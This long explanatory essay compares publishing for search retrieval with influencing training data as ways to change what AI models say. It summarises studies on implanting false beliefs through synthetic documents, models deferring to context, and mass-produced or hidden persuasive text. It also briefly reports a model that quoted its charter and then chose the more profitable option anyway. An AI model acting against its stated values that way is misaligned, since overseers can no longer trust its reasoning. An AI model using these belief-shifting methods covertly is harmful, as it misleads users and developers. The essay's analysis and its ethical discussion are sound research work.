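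How well any of this works is largely unknown. Google's policy pages don't give figures for how much manipulation the policies prevent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the domains cited in overviews were more credible on average than those in the ordinary results beside them, but its data predate the policy change. The hula-hoop hoax shows that removing one false answer doesn't stop others from appearing the same way. Google's penalties also apply only to its own search. ChatGPT retrieves mostly different pages, so a site could lose its place in Google's results and still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

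These rules are unlikely to hurt the beekeeper if she publishes one good page and other beekeepers write about her method because they find it useful. If she instead put twenty lightly reworded copies on twenty sites, Google could treat them as spam and remove them all, including the original.

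## Which route has the greater effect

For a single author with a few pages, search has the greater effect. One page can change an answer within a day, whereas changing it through training usually takes hundreds or thousands of pages and about a year or more. But text that changes a model's weights also affects the answers given to people who never turn on search, and the model is more likely to state the claim without attributing it to a source and to argue for it when challenged.

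### Supplying new knowledge

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both routes on events from 2024, using three models of about 7 billion parameters whose training data ended earlier. Other models wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's accounts of the events. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

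| What the models received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28–33% |
| Further training on the articles | 32–39% |
| Retrieval of passages from the articles | 65–75% |
| Finetuning on example questions and answers | 81–88% |

The second row is closest to an author's situation, because an author supplies articles. It may understate what training can do. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and they describe 1,000-token passages but a limit of 300 tokens per training sequence, so much of the text may have been left out of training. The last row probably overstates the effect of training, because the practice questions and the test questions came from the same passages.

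Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, found a similar gap with 117 news articles and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Training on the articles alone helped only modestly, and adding many reworded versions helped much more. The model did almost as well when a search tool fetched the best-matching article as when the researchers gave it the right one. Accuracy dropped markedly when the tool fetched five short excerpts instead of a whole article, and a writer has no control over such settings. The tool also had only 117 articles to search, so finding the right one was far easier than on the web.

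Training can catch up with retrieval if there is enough text. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 265 stories into up to 700 million tokens of new documents, questions and answers, roughly 400 times the length of the originals. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this material answered 68.2% of questions about the stories correctly, compared with 65.3% for the same model without this training but with retrieval. Across two models and three sets of documents, training beat retrieval in five of six cases.

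Larger models needed less text. Han and colleagues estimate from the trend in their results that a 14-billion-parameter model would match retrieval after training on 102 times the original text, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model after 813 times. For the beekeeper's 2,000-token essay, 102 times would be about 204,000 tokens of restatements, which is in line with the earlier working figure of one or two hundred exposures. However, synthetic text made up about 90% of the training data in this experiment, and it would be a far smaller share of pretraining data.

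Developers may eventually blur the distinction between the routes. *RING* (2026) describes a model that stores new documents in a dedicated part of its weights and learns to search that memory without an external search tool. The model matched or beat ordinary retrieval on news from after the original model's cutoff.

### When a page contradicts what the model learned

The beekeeper's page on hive entrances has a further obstacle, because a model that reads it has already learned the usual advice. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes how older studies disagreed about whether models follow their training or a text that contradicts it. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the contradicting text about 96% of the time. The 2021 study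 swapped names inside existing passages, so the rest of each passage still fitted the original answer. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

Jeripity Venkata tested more recent models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. In the simplest test, one sentence stating a wrong answer came before the question. In another, the model answered first, and the user then presented the sentence, saying it came from a new source that disagreed. In a smaller test, with 100 of the questions, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

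| Model | Sentence before the question | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

An assistant that searches before it answers is in roughly the same position as the models in the first column, so a page in its search results is more likely to influence the answer. If the assistant answers from memory and the user then asks it to check, the page is less likely to change the answer, particularly on a well-known subject. The wording of a developer's instructions can matter more than either the timing of the search or how well known the subject is.

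These rates probably overstate how easily a page displaces real knowledge. Without the sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the sentence often replaced a wrong guess. But Claude and GPT-5.5 followed it 99% of the time even on the most famous subjects. The rates are probably also too high because the test supplied a single sentence and nothing that contradicted it, while a search for hive entrances would return several pages that recommend facing south-east.

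Open models resisted the context more often in a similar test. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the capital. On average, the models still gave the real capital about 30% of the time. Larger models relied on memory more, though this varied between model families. Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the context, so an essay that explains its claim should influence a model more than a one-line assertion.

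The wording of the question had an even larger effect. In one 14-billion-parameter model, it changed the rate of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a preference for memory or context isn't a stable property of a model. The beekeeper therefore can't assume that a page that changes an assistant's answer to one phrasing of a question will also change its answer to another.

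### What a model can do with the fact

The two routes also differ in how flexibly the model can use a fact. Suppose every page about the method contains the sentence "The Ellerby count takes nine minutes." Training on that sentence makes "nine minutes" more likely after "The Ellerby count takes". It does not directly make "the Ellerby count" more likely after "The mite check that takes nine minutes is". The model might therefore answer "How long does an Ellerby count take?" and still fail on "Which mite check takes nine minutes?" If the page is in the context, the model can use the sentence in either direction.

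Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two routes using invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that put each name before its description. They then gave the model a description and asked it to choose from four names. Its accuracy was close to zero, worse than guessing, because it tended to choose other names that had come at the end of sentences in training. When the researchers instead put the whole training set in the context, the model was right almost every time.

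The failure is less severe when a fact belongs to a larger body of knowledge. Models finetuned on a more elaborate set of invented facts about animals and objects answered some reversed questions correctly, perhaps because other statements supported the same conclusion. Reasoning before answering also helped a little in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), where it let models recover some reversed facts, but having the text in context still worked best.

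The remedy is to state the fact in both directions. When Lampinen and colleagues added machine-written rephrasings and reversals to the training data, the finetuned model did about as well on the celebrity questions as it had with the text in context. The beekeeper could include a sentence like "For a mite check that takes only nine minutes, use the Ellerby count." A developer's rewriting software might also produce such a sentence.

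### Training a model to believe its prompt

Knowledge from the context is more flexible, but a model tends to treat it as someone else's claim. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models often abandoned beliefs from a prompt when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger tried to give prompts the same effect as synthetic document finetuning (SDF), so that safety researchers wouldn't need to train a new model for every false belief they wanted to study.

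Researchers placed a false claim in a labelled slot in the system prompt and counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, met this test on 9% of simple questions. When it went along with a claim, it almost always cited the prompt.

The researchers then finetuned the model on about 100 documents for each of many other false claims. Each document followed its own claim in the labelled slot, so the model learned to write as if whatever was in the slot were true. Belief in claims the model had never seen in training rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. An appendix gives lower rates for answers that never cite the prompt, about 54% after 100 claims and 76% after 4,000, so the main figures may include some answers that cite it.

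The resulting beliefs were still weaker than those from ordinary SDF when users pushed back or asked questions that assumed the truth. The training also worked less well for claims about events after the model's cutoff, because the model had no knowledge of them and attributed the claims to the prompt. After the same training, about 90% of a 27-billion-parameter model's answers followed the claim, but no more than 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt.

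Some evidence from inside the 8-billion-parameter model suggests that training did more than make it act as if the false claims were true. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. While the models answered, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often in the original model but rarely in the trained one. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that didn't mention the prompt. The model then matched SDF on some tests, but it may only have learned not to mention the prompt.

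A single sentence in the prompt thus had much of the effect that took 10,000 documents per claim in the SDF models, but only after training on about a million documents about other claims. An outside author can't arrange that training. For ordinary assistants, the starting point of 9% is more relevant, and it suggests that an answer based on the beekeeper's page will usually attribute the claim to the page. She may want that attribution for a new method with her name on it.

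### How the routes affect each other

Training affects what a model searches for. In Chen and Koudas's study, ChatGPT added brand names to its queries, and many of them presumably came from its weights. If a model has learned that the Ellerby count is a way to check for mites, it could search for the method by name when a user asks only about mites.

Training data also affects which retrieved pages a model uses. When retrieved passages contradict each other, models tend to use the one that agrees with their training, according to earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata cites. A corpus full of south-east entrances therefore puts the beekeeper at a disadvantage both in what the model learns and in whether it uses her page when others contradict it. Familiar product names had a similar advantage in Chen and Koudas's tests.

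Using both routes can also have a greater effect than using either alone. In all six of Han and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained on the documents and given retrieval beat both the trained model without retrieval and the untrained model with it. It beat the untrained model with retrieval by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

A page written for search can also end up in a training corpus, because search crawlers and training crawlers can read the same public web. A title that asks a question, followed by a direct answer, matches users' queries and resembles the examples that some quality classifiers score highly. People may also copy an assistant's answer onto their own websites, which could add more copies of the fact to later training data. These links are plausible, but none of the experiments here traces a page from search results into a later model.

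### The comparison

The two routes are hardest to compare on reach. Once a model has learned a fact, every user of that model can get it, including people who run a downloaded copy offline. But a page can be in ten training corpora and still reach nobody through training if it appears too few times for a model to learn what it says. Search can bring the page to any assistant that uses the web, including models trained before the page existed, but only when someone asks a question that leads to it.

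| Point | Training route | Context route |
|---|---|---|
| Text needed | One or two hundred exposures for a new fact, by the earlier estimate. Slocum and colleagues needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents for most established beliefs. | One page in a data void, as in the BBC test. On a crowded subject, the page must also outrank others. |
| Delay | Almost 11 months at best for Olmo 3, and nearly two years for a page that just misses a yearly update. | Less than a day in the BBC test. |
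| Models and users reached | All users of any model that learns the claim. Many developers draw on Common Crawl, so one page can enter several corpora. | Users whose questions lead to the page. ChatGPT cited about 3 of every 26 pages its search returned in Chen and Koudas's study. |
| Persistence | As long as people use the model. The next model has to learn the claim again, but old crawls can preserve a deleted page. | As long as the page stays online and ranks well. Chen and Koudas found only 15% overlap in cited pages when they repeated a question the same day. |
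| Depth | Slocum and colleagues' models used implanted claims in related tasks and mostly defended them. Lampinen and colleagues found that trained facts can fail in reverse. | Jeripity Venkata's models followed an unopposed sentence 85% to 99% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger's ordinary model usually credited the prompt. |
| Dependence on others | Crawlers, filters and classifiers decide once per corpus. Olmo 3's final mix kept at most a third of the web pages that had passed earlier filters. | A search engine decides for every question. Retrieval and rank explained 32% of the variation in citations within a website, and page features 2.8%. |

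### Which route suits which aim

Search is the better route for a new fact whenever the user's question names the subject or something close to it. For those questions, the beekeeper needs one clear page that assistants can find. Training matters more for questions that don't mention the Ellerby count, because the model has to know of the method before it can suggest or search for it. Independent restatements of the method help with both routes.

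A contested belief is hard to change by either route, but a page found through search competes with fewer opposing pages. If one of the five pages in an assistant's context supports her view, that view has a 20% share. Reaching the same share in a training corpus would take 1,250 pages, against the 5,000 opposing pages assumed earlier. Through search, she can realistically aim for an answer that mentions the disagreement. To change what models say by default, many beekeepers would have to change what they write.

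Search also has the greater effect on what models recommend, especially for something they don't know yet. Mentions on independent pages matter so much in search that the beekeeper would gain more from getting the Ellerby count into a bee club's guide to mites than from polishing her own site. A method that models already know from training has an advantage that a new one can't quickly match.

Giving a model a trait is the one aim for which search is nearly useless. A search might return an article about how assistants should admit uncertainty when someone asks about AI and honesty, but not when someone describes a sick bee colony. The tendency to admit uncertainty therefore has to be in the model's weights or in the developer's instructions.

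## Estimating what one author can achieve

One essay rarely gives a model enough exposures to learn a new term, but an essay that other people take up might. An author can make a rough estimate in advance by multiplying four quantities:

exposures = statements published × restatement factor × survival probability × repeats in training

The number of statements published includes only those on the author's own pages. The restatement factor is the total number of statements of the claim on the web divided by the number the author published, so it is 1 if nobody else states the claim and 10 if other people add nine statements for each of hers. Survival is the chance that a page reaches the training mix, and repeats are the number of times the model trains on that page.

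Estimates of what one author can achieve are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces mentions of people and things through a model's pretraining data, found that frequency alone doesn't determine what the model learns and forgets.

In the tables below, the low column holds the values least favourable to the author. Values marked "assumed" are guesses chosen to give a plausible range.

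### A new term from one essay

The beekeeper's essay mentions twice that the Ellerby count takes nine minutes.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements in the essay (assumed) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Restatement factor (assumed) | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Statements across the web | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Survival (assumed) | 1.5% | 30% | 50% |
| Repeats in training (assumed) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Exposures** | **0.03** | **12** | **300** |

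The middle column is fairly generous. Its survival rate, about twice the earlier middle estimate of 14%, suits plain, direct pages on sites open to crawlers. At 14% survival and 1.5 repeats, the same 20 statements would give about four exposures.

Even twelve exposures is far fewer than the one or two hundred that a large model probably needs, or the 300 that small models needed in experiments. Spread evenly over K2-Horizon's pretraining, they would be about 1.3 trillion tokens apart. Chang and colleagues estimated that gains no longer build up when exposures are even a quarter that far apart, so the model would forget each exposure long before the next.

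Restatement matters most here because it can increase the most. If every page survived, the middle estimate would rise only from 12 to 40. If training repeated every page seven times, it would rise to 42. Reaching 200 exposures through restatement alone would take about 330 statements across the web. The beekeeper could write those herself, but hundreds of posts by one person about one number would look like spam and would vary less than the same number of statements by other people.

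In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, software engineer and blogger Sean Goedecke points out that many more people know the term "glue work" than have seen the Tanya Reilly talk that popularized it. The term refers to the under-rewarded coordination that holds a team together. Language models are also trained on far more discussion of such ideas than on the original sources. Goedecke reports that GPT-5 immediately uses the term "glue work" when asked about coordination work.

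That is a single anecdote, and Goedecke has written about glue work himself. But a trained model has more trouble producing a name from a description than a description from a name, and ordinary discussion includes sentences in both orders. If a bee club taught the Ellerby count in its beginners' course, the members' write-ups could do more to help a future model learn the term than another year of the beekeeper's posts.

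### A contested belief

In the closest experiments, replacing an existing belief took 1 to 5 million tokens, or 750,000 to 3.75 million words. The beekeeper would need two to ten years to write that much at 1,000 words a day, all about hive entrances. This estimate assumes that every word reaches the training data exactly once, whereas the table uses the survival rates and repeats from the previous case.

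| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed in training (middle value assumed) | 5 million | 2.5 million | 1 million |
| The same in words | 3.75 million | 1.9 million | 750,000 |
| Survival × repeats (assumed) | 0.015 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Words to publish | 250 million | 3.1 million | 500,000 |
| **Years at 1,000 words a day (assumed)** | **685** | **8.6** | **1.4** |

These figures leave out the effect of opposing text. If a model learns each view in proportion to its share of the training text, and the filters treat both sides alike, then survival rates and repeats cancel out and only the ratio of pages matters. Matching the 5,000 opposing pages assumed earlier, at 1,500 words each, would take her more than 20 years. Getting her view to a 10% probability would take about 560 pages, or a little over two years.

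The number of opposing pages therefore matters most, and she can reduce it only by persuading the people who write them. A guide that replaces its advice about south-east entrances with hers adds a page to her side and removes one from the other. She would need 5,000 new pages to match the other side, but only 2,500 converted ones. If many guides copy their advice from a few handbooks (another assumption), changing one handbook could eventually convert hundreds of pages. The effect would be gradual, because old crawls still contain the earlier versions.

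### A trait

The amounts of text that changed a model's character ranged from 14 million to 5.5 billion tokens. Even the smallest amount would take one person 29 years to write at 1,000 words a day. A language model could produce it far faster, but a developer would still have to train on the text.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of documents | 5.5 billion | 500 million | 14 million |
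| Years for one person at 1,000 words a day | 11,300 | 1,030 | 29 |
| Cost if a model writes them, at $3 per 100,000 words (assumed) | $124,000 | $11,000 | $300 |
| **Chance that a developer uses them (assumed)** | **0.1%** | **1%** | **10%** |

The price is based on *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, where Silverbook estimated that generating a 100,000-word book costs a few dollars. He guessed that training sets contained about 700 million words of fiction about badly behaved AIs and 300 million about good ones, and that doubling the 300 million would cost about $7,000. The chances in the last row are not based on data.

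This plan became Hyperstition, a project that produced about a billion tokens and supplied stories to Tice and colleagues. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron released the first 5,000 novels and reported that some people at AI labs were already experimenting with the project's output. *Special Persona Training* describes mildly positive results from a second set of stories, about angelic beings who always help humanity. But blunt, repetitive statements that the beings are good seemed to work better than stories, and the project's author became more pessimistic about using fiction to shape character.

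Adoption by developers matters most, and writing a lot does little to secure it because developers can generate text themselves. Careful examples are harder to produce. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite every answer in one set of training conversations to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour after training was 19% instead of about 1%.

An outsider's best contribution may therefore be a small, well-made dataset with evidence that it works. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a purpose-built dataset that pairs synthetic documents with questions and answers on similar content to test which generalizes better. The beekeeper could publish fifty real cases of sick colonies under an open licence. Each would give the symptoms, what an assistant could and couldn't conclude from them, and what the laboratory found. A developer could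 use these cases as a test or as templates for thousands more.

### Whether writing now gives lasting influence

Writers disagree about whether it is worth writing with models in mind. Gwern thinks it is, because in return for a little writing, every developer competes to make its models more useful to him. He also suspects that early training text could matter more than later text, since future models will learn partly from data that earlier models generate. As an example of influence, he says that current models have a mentor persona called "Gwern", which the pseudonymous writer Janus traces to Gwern's early essays about GPT-3.

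The economist Tyler Cowen similarly argues in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* that, as more people put their questions to language models, persuading the models even slightly will increase a writer's influence. He also thinks writing for them is probably a writer's best chance of intellectual immortality, because models will retain knowledge of thinkers whom people forget.

The "Gwern" persona is consistent with the estimates, but it is a poor guide to what the beekeeper can achieve. Gwern has published under one name for about two decades, and many people discuss his work, so he has many statements and a high restatement factor. The persona is evidence that models recognize him, but not that they share his values.

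The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* asks whether an author's influence will compound or become diluted as models improve. The exposure formula suggests that either could happen. If models already use a term, people will learn it from them and write about it, which raises the restatement factor for the next model. A term that gets only twelve exposures never reaches that point, because the model doesn't learn it. Compounding would therefore favour ideas that are already well known. Neither Gwern nor The American Scholar measures compounding. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher interviewed by the magazine, expects authors to have an "uninspiring amount of influence" if smarter AIs rely less on human ideas.

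Cowen also recommends being nice to AIs, in case they favour writers who treat them as important, though he calls this conjecture. Goedecke disagrees, because models don't consciously choose what to use from their training data. The formula supports Goedecke, since flattery has no obvious effect on any of its four factors.

Goedecke writes so that models will pass his ideas on to other people. He recommends writing more than usual and keeping pages free to read and easy to scrape. The estimate for a new term supports this aim, but writing more is the weaker part of his advice unless other people respond to the writing. A clear page is also worth writing because it can reach readers through search, even if no model learns it.

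Goedecke thinks that writing to shape the personality of future AIs is pointless, because one person may never outweigh the rest of the training data and, if influence proves possible, AI companies will probably take control of it. The estimate for a trait supports his view in the case of public essays. Documents can change a model's behaviour, but only in amounts and at stages that developers control.

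His prediction about companies is already partly true. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested adding a developer's values to other people's writing by annotating about 10% of a model's pretraining documents with first-person reflections based on a constitution. Doing this from the start of pretraining worked better than doing it only in midtraining. A developer using this method could include the beekeeper's essay in the corpus with a comment expressing the developer's values.

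### Three objections from Scott Alexander

The essayist Scott Alexander is more doubtful. In *Writing For The AIs*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he says he is happy for a model to refer people to his posts, but he thinks that within a few years models will be able to review the evidence on a topic just as well themselves. He also gives three reasons to doubt that a good essay arguing for atheism would make future models more likely to be atheists.

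**The essay is lost among other text.** If a model averages everything in its corpus, one essay about religion has very little effect among all the other writing on the subject. The estimate for a contested belief supports this objection, but religion is an extreme case because people have written about it for millennia. The objection is weaker for questions fewer people have written about. It doesn't apply in the same way to the Ellerby count, because no other text competes with that claim and the difficulty is reaching the minimum number of exposures.

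**Post-training overrides it.** Alexander expects companies to train their models to be neutral on religion, whatever the corpus contains. The evidence on character supports this objection well, since a few contrary examples undid most of the effect of Baines and colleagues' documents. In their test with reinforcement learning, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter word for word in its reasoning, then chose the more profitable crew anyway. But developers have little reason to train a model to be neutral about hive entrances, and even less to suppress the length of a mite count. The objection is therefore stronger for traits and sensitive subjects than for ordinary facts.

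Current evidence suggests that what a model learns in training can survive its own reasoning, at least for factual claims, since the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted held up when models reasoned for longer. In one case, the model noted that baking cakes at 350°F is common advice, then decided that the implanted 450°F was best. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little incentive to criticize their own firm beliefs. However, they tested isolated facts, and they warn that values, and more capable models, may behave differently. A superintelligent AI could think about religion far beyond anything an essay could add.

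Even if Alexander is right about future models, they can reason their way to an argument more easily than to an observation. A very capable model might work out whether the direction of a hive entrance should matter, but not how long the beekeeper's counts took or what happened to the forty colonies she turned to face north. In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern likewise advises writers to avoid facts that are already well documented and to record failures, exceptions and practical knowledge that nobody has written down.

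### Whether authors should try

Alexander also has ethical doubts. He separates the values that let people with different ideals live together, such as freedom and fairness, from the ideals themselves. He argues that an AI would already need the shared values before it thought of consulting anyone, and that personal ideals by definition should not be imposed on others. That leaves little for an author to pass on ethically. He couldn't think of any books to recommend when a well-connected acquaintance asked him for some to include in a corpus meant to teach AIs humanity's collective wisdom.

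A model learns from those who do write, so staying silent doesn't make it neutral. Gwern describes not writing as giving up one's role in the future. The American Scholar compares writing for AI to voting, which people do without expecting to decide the result.

The comparison with voting works only if each author has something like one vote. When the beekeeper publishes an essay under her own name, readers can check her reasons and reply. If she convinces other beekeepers and they write about it, the balance of text changes because opinion has changed. Mass-produced pages change the balance without convincing anyone, and a model that follows the balance may not be able to distinguish 5,000 beekeepers from one person running a script. The Hanover Institute produced 560,000 words in nine days, three quarters of the low end of the estimate for a contested belief, so this is no longer difficult.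 Hiding who wrote or paid for the text also prevents readers and developers from allowing for the author's interests.

Machine-written text can be published without deception. Silverbook's project disclosed how it had made its stories and offered them openly, so developers could inspect them and decline to use them. Scattering the same stories across the web under thousands of invented names would have denied developers that choice. *Special Persona Training* also raises the concern that telling a deployed model it is an angelic being could confuse it about what it is.

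Gwern advises against trying to manipulate models with invented documents, mainly because he expects models to detect them. He suggests using comments in a page's code, which readers don't normally see, to label quoted text as wrong or fictional. Such a label misleads nobody, but using the same hidden space to argue for something the visible page doesn't mention would be disguised persuasion.

An author who introduces a new term has a particular duty to be accurate, because no other page will contradict her. If the count really takes fifteen minutes, every restatement of "nine" teaches models the error, and her correction then has to appear in training data often enough to displace it. Adding a warning to the old text may not help much, since Slocum and colleagues found that notes calling a document false had little effect when the claim was plausible. She should time the method properly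 before encouraging anyone to repeat the figure, and say in the essay how many counts the figure is based on.

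## Testing whether published text changed a model

A model can answer that an Ellerby count takes nine minutes without having been trained on the beekeeper's essay. It might have found her page through search, been right by chance, or picked up the number from her question. To rule these out, she has to ask with search switched off and compare the answers with an older model's, and with answers about things she never published. She has to do part of this work before publication, while she can still choose at random what to publish.

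### Searching open corpora

The first check is whether the text could have reached a model. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* explains how to look up a web address and see when the crawler captured it. Each monthly crawl has its own index, so a writer would have to search every one since publication.

She can search for the wording itself with infini-gram mini. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software sorts every position in a corpus by the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the software can count them by finding the first and the last. Indexing 46 terabytes took one machine 50 days, but a search takes seconds. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, the tool covers the Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025 and two older corpora, and its searches are case-sensitive. If "Ellerby count" turned up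 in a corpus older than her essay, someone else had used the phrase first.

Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* describes a related tool that searches all of OLMo 2's training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool can count places where two phrases occur within 100 tokens of each other, such as "Ellerby count" and "nine minutes". *LMEnt* found that a model's accuracy correlated more closely with the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer than with the number mentioning either one. But exact searches miss indirect references such as "her mite check".

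OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer and highlights long, unusual word sequences that appear verbatim in the training data of Ai2's models, then shows up to ten documents for each. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) warn in *OLMoTrace* that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A missing match also proves little. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a piece of code broke up the matches, so the tool often failed to rank the true source first.

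For closed models, all of this is weak evidence. The essay's presence in Common Crawl shows only that it passed the first step. In the earlier middle estimate, knowing that the developer's crawler had captured the page would raise its chance of reaching the training mix from 14% to about 24%. An essay missing from Common Crawl could still have reached the training mix, because some developers run their own crawlers.

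### Separating search from training

The beekeeper should ask the model each question in a new conversation, with search and any memory of earlier chats turned off, and then ask it again with search on. An API with no search tool is a safer way to rule out search and memory than a consumer app, and a downloaded model running offline is safer still. If the model answers correctly only with search on, her page is probably reaching the model through its context.

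She then needs to compare a model from before publication with one from after it. The older model is best chosen by release date, from those released before the essay appeared, because stated cutoffs can be wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI acknowledges using some training data from after its official cutoff. Asking the model for its cutoff is also unreliable. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* describes an Ai2 model that gave a false date, which Ai2 traced to the model's post-training data.

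The newer model's training cutoff should be well after the text was published, since the developer may have collected some sources long before the stated cutoff. Companies also withdraw old models, so the tester should save the older model's answers, or a copy of the model if it can be downloaded.

### Claims that were never published

A newer model may answer more questions correctly simply because it guesses better. Control claims measure this. Suppose the beekeeper has 40 unpublished observations from her own hives, such as how long a task took or how many colonies survived a treatment. She draws 20 at random, publishes those and keeps the rest private. Then:

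effect of publishing = change for published claims − change for private claims

Without the random draw, she might publish the most surprising observations, which are also the hardest to guess. An auditor who arrives after publication has to make up controls of the same form, such as a "Harrow tally" that takes twelve minutes. These help catch guesses, but they may differ from the real claims in ways the auditor doesn't notice.

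The controls also have to stay private during the test. If the developer trains on users' conversations, asking about the controls in an ordinary chat could put them into the next model's training data.

### Recall, repetition and belief

A single question can't show how well a model has learned a claim. For the nine-minute figure, a test could include these:

| What it tests | Prompt | Result to look for |
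|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Complete the sentence "The Ellerby count takes" | The essay's own words |
| Recall | How long should I set aside for an Ellerby count? | Nine minutes |
| Use | How many Ellerby counts can I do in three hours? | 20, whereas a guess of ten minutes would give 18 |
| Resistance to challenge | My bee club says it takes fifteen minutes. Are you sure? | The model keeps to nine over several turns |

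A model that passes only the first test has memorized a sentence. The last two tests are closer to how the earlier experiments measured belief depth. Models often change correct answers when challenged, even about well-known facts, so she should also challenge the model about some of those facts and compare the results.

The most useful test of the claim about hive entrances is a task that doesn't mention the dispute, such as planning an apiary for ten hives. A model's output might mention that some beekeepers doubt the usual advice but still have every hive facing south-east.

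Each test question should be asked in many phrasings, because wording can change an answer more than training does. The tester should also set the scoring rules in advance and have the answers graded by someone who doesn't know which model wrote them. Otherwise, a grader could easily accept an answer such as "about ten minutes" from the newer model and reject the same answer from the older one.

### How a leading question misleads

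Suppose she asks, "Why does the Ellerby count take only nine minutes?" The question supplies both the name and the number, so a model that has never encountered the method can still give an answer that sounds informed, such as that the count samples just a few frames and needs no laboratory equipment.

She can check this by asking the model why the Harrow tally takes only twelve minutes. Suppose the model accepts the premise in 70 of 100 questions about published claims and 68 of 100 about made-up ones. Almost all of the 70% would then come from the model's habit of going along with the user.

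Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. If she asks whether it's true that the direction a hive faces makes no difference, she should also ask, in a separate conversation, whether it's true that the direction matters. A model that agrees both times hasn't adopted her view. Multiple-choice questions are less misleading, but a model can still guess some of the answers.

### A test with 200 questions

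Suppose the beekeeper asks ten questions about each of her 20 published observations, with search off. The older model answers 24 of the 200 correctly (12%) and the newer one 38 (19%). All the results in this example are invented. The simplest calculation is:

difference = 19% − 12% = 7 percentage points

standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.6 points

95% confidence interval = 7 ± 1.96 × 3.6, or about −0.1 to 14.1 points

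If she repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This one barely includes zero, so the improvement could be due to chance.

That calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both models answered the same questions. Say that both models were right on 18 questions, only the older one on 6 and only the newer one on 20. The standard error then depends on the 26 questions where they differed:

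standard error = √(26 − 14² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 2.5 points

The interval narrows to between 2.1 and 11.9 points, which excludes zero, but this calculation assumes that the ten questions about each observation are independent. They aren't, because a model that has learned the observation will tend to get several of them right. If the changes within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.3 (assumed), the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the interval includes zero again.

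The private observations reduce the estimate further. Suppose accuracy on 200 questions about them rose from 11% to 15%, with 15 questions answered correctly by both models, 7 by only the older model and 15 by only the newer one. This 4-point rise, on claims that nobody had published, would be more than half the size of the 7-point rise.

| Calculation | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
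| Treating the two models' answers as unrelated | 7 points | −0.1 to 14.1 |
| Pairing answers to the same question | 7 points | 2.1 to 11.9 |
| Also allowing for ten questions per observation | 7 points | −2.4 to 16.4 |
| Also subtracting the change for private observations | 3 points | −9.9 to 15.9 |

She should report the last row, which is compatible with no effect and also with quite a large one. To narrow that range, she needs more observations. More wordings would barely help, because with a correlation of 0.3, 20 observations can never be worth more than about 67 independent questions (20 ÷ 0.3).

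Even if the interval clearly excluded zero, the result could have other explanations. Another beekeeper might have published some of the same observations independently, or the provider might have run a search she couldn't see. She might also have tested several models and reported only the best result. With six models and no real effect, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is about 26%, if the results are independent. But if other people restated her observations after reading her essay, the effect of their writing is part of her influence and shouldn't be subtracted.

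### Planting a harmless detail

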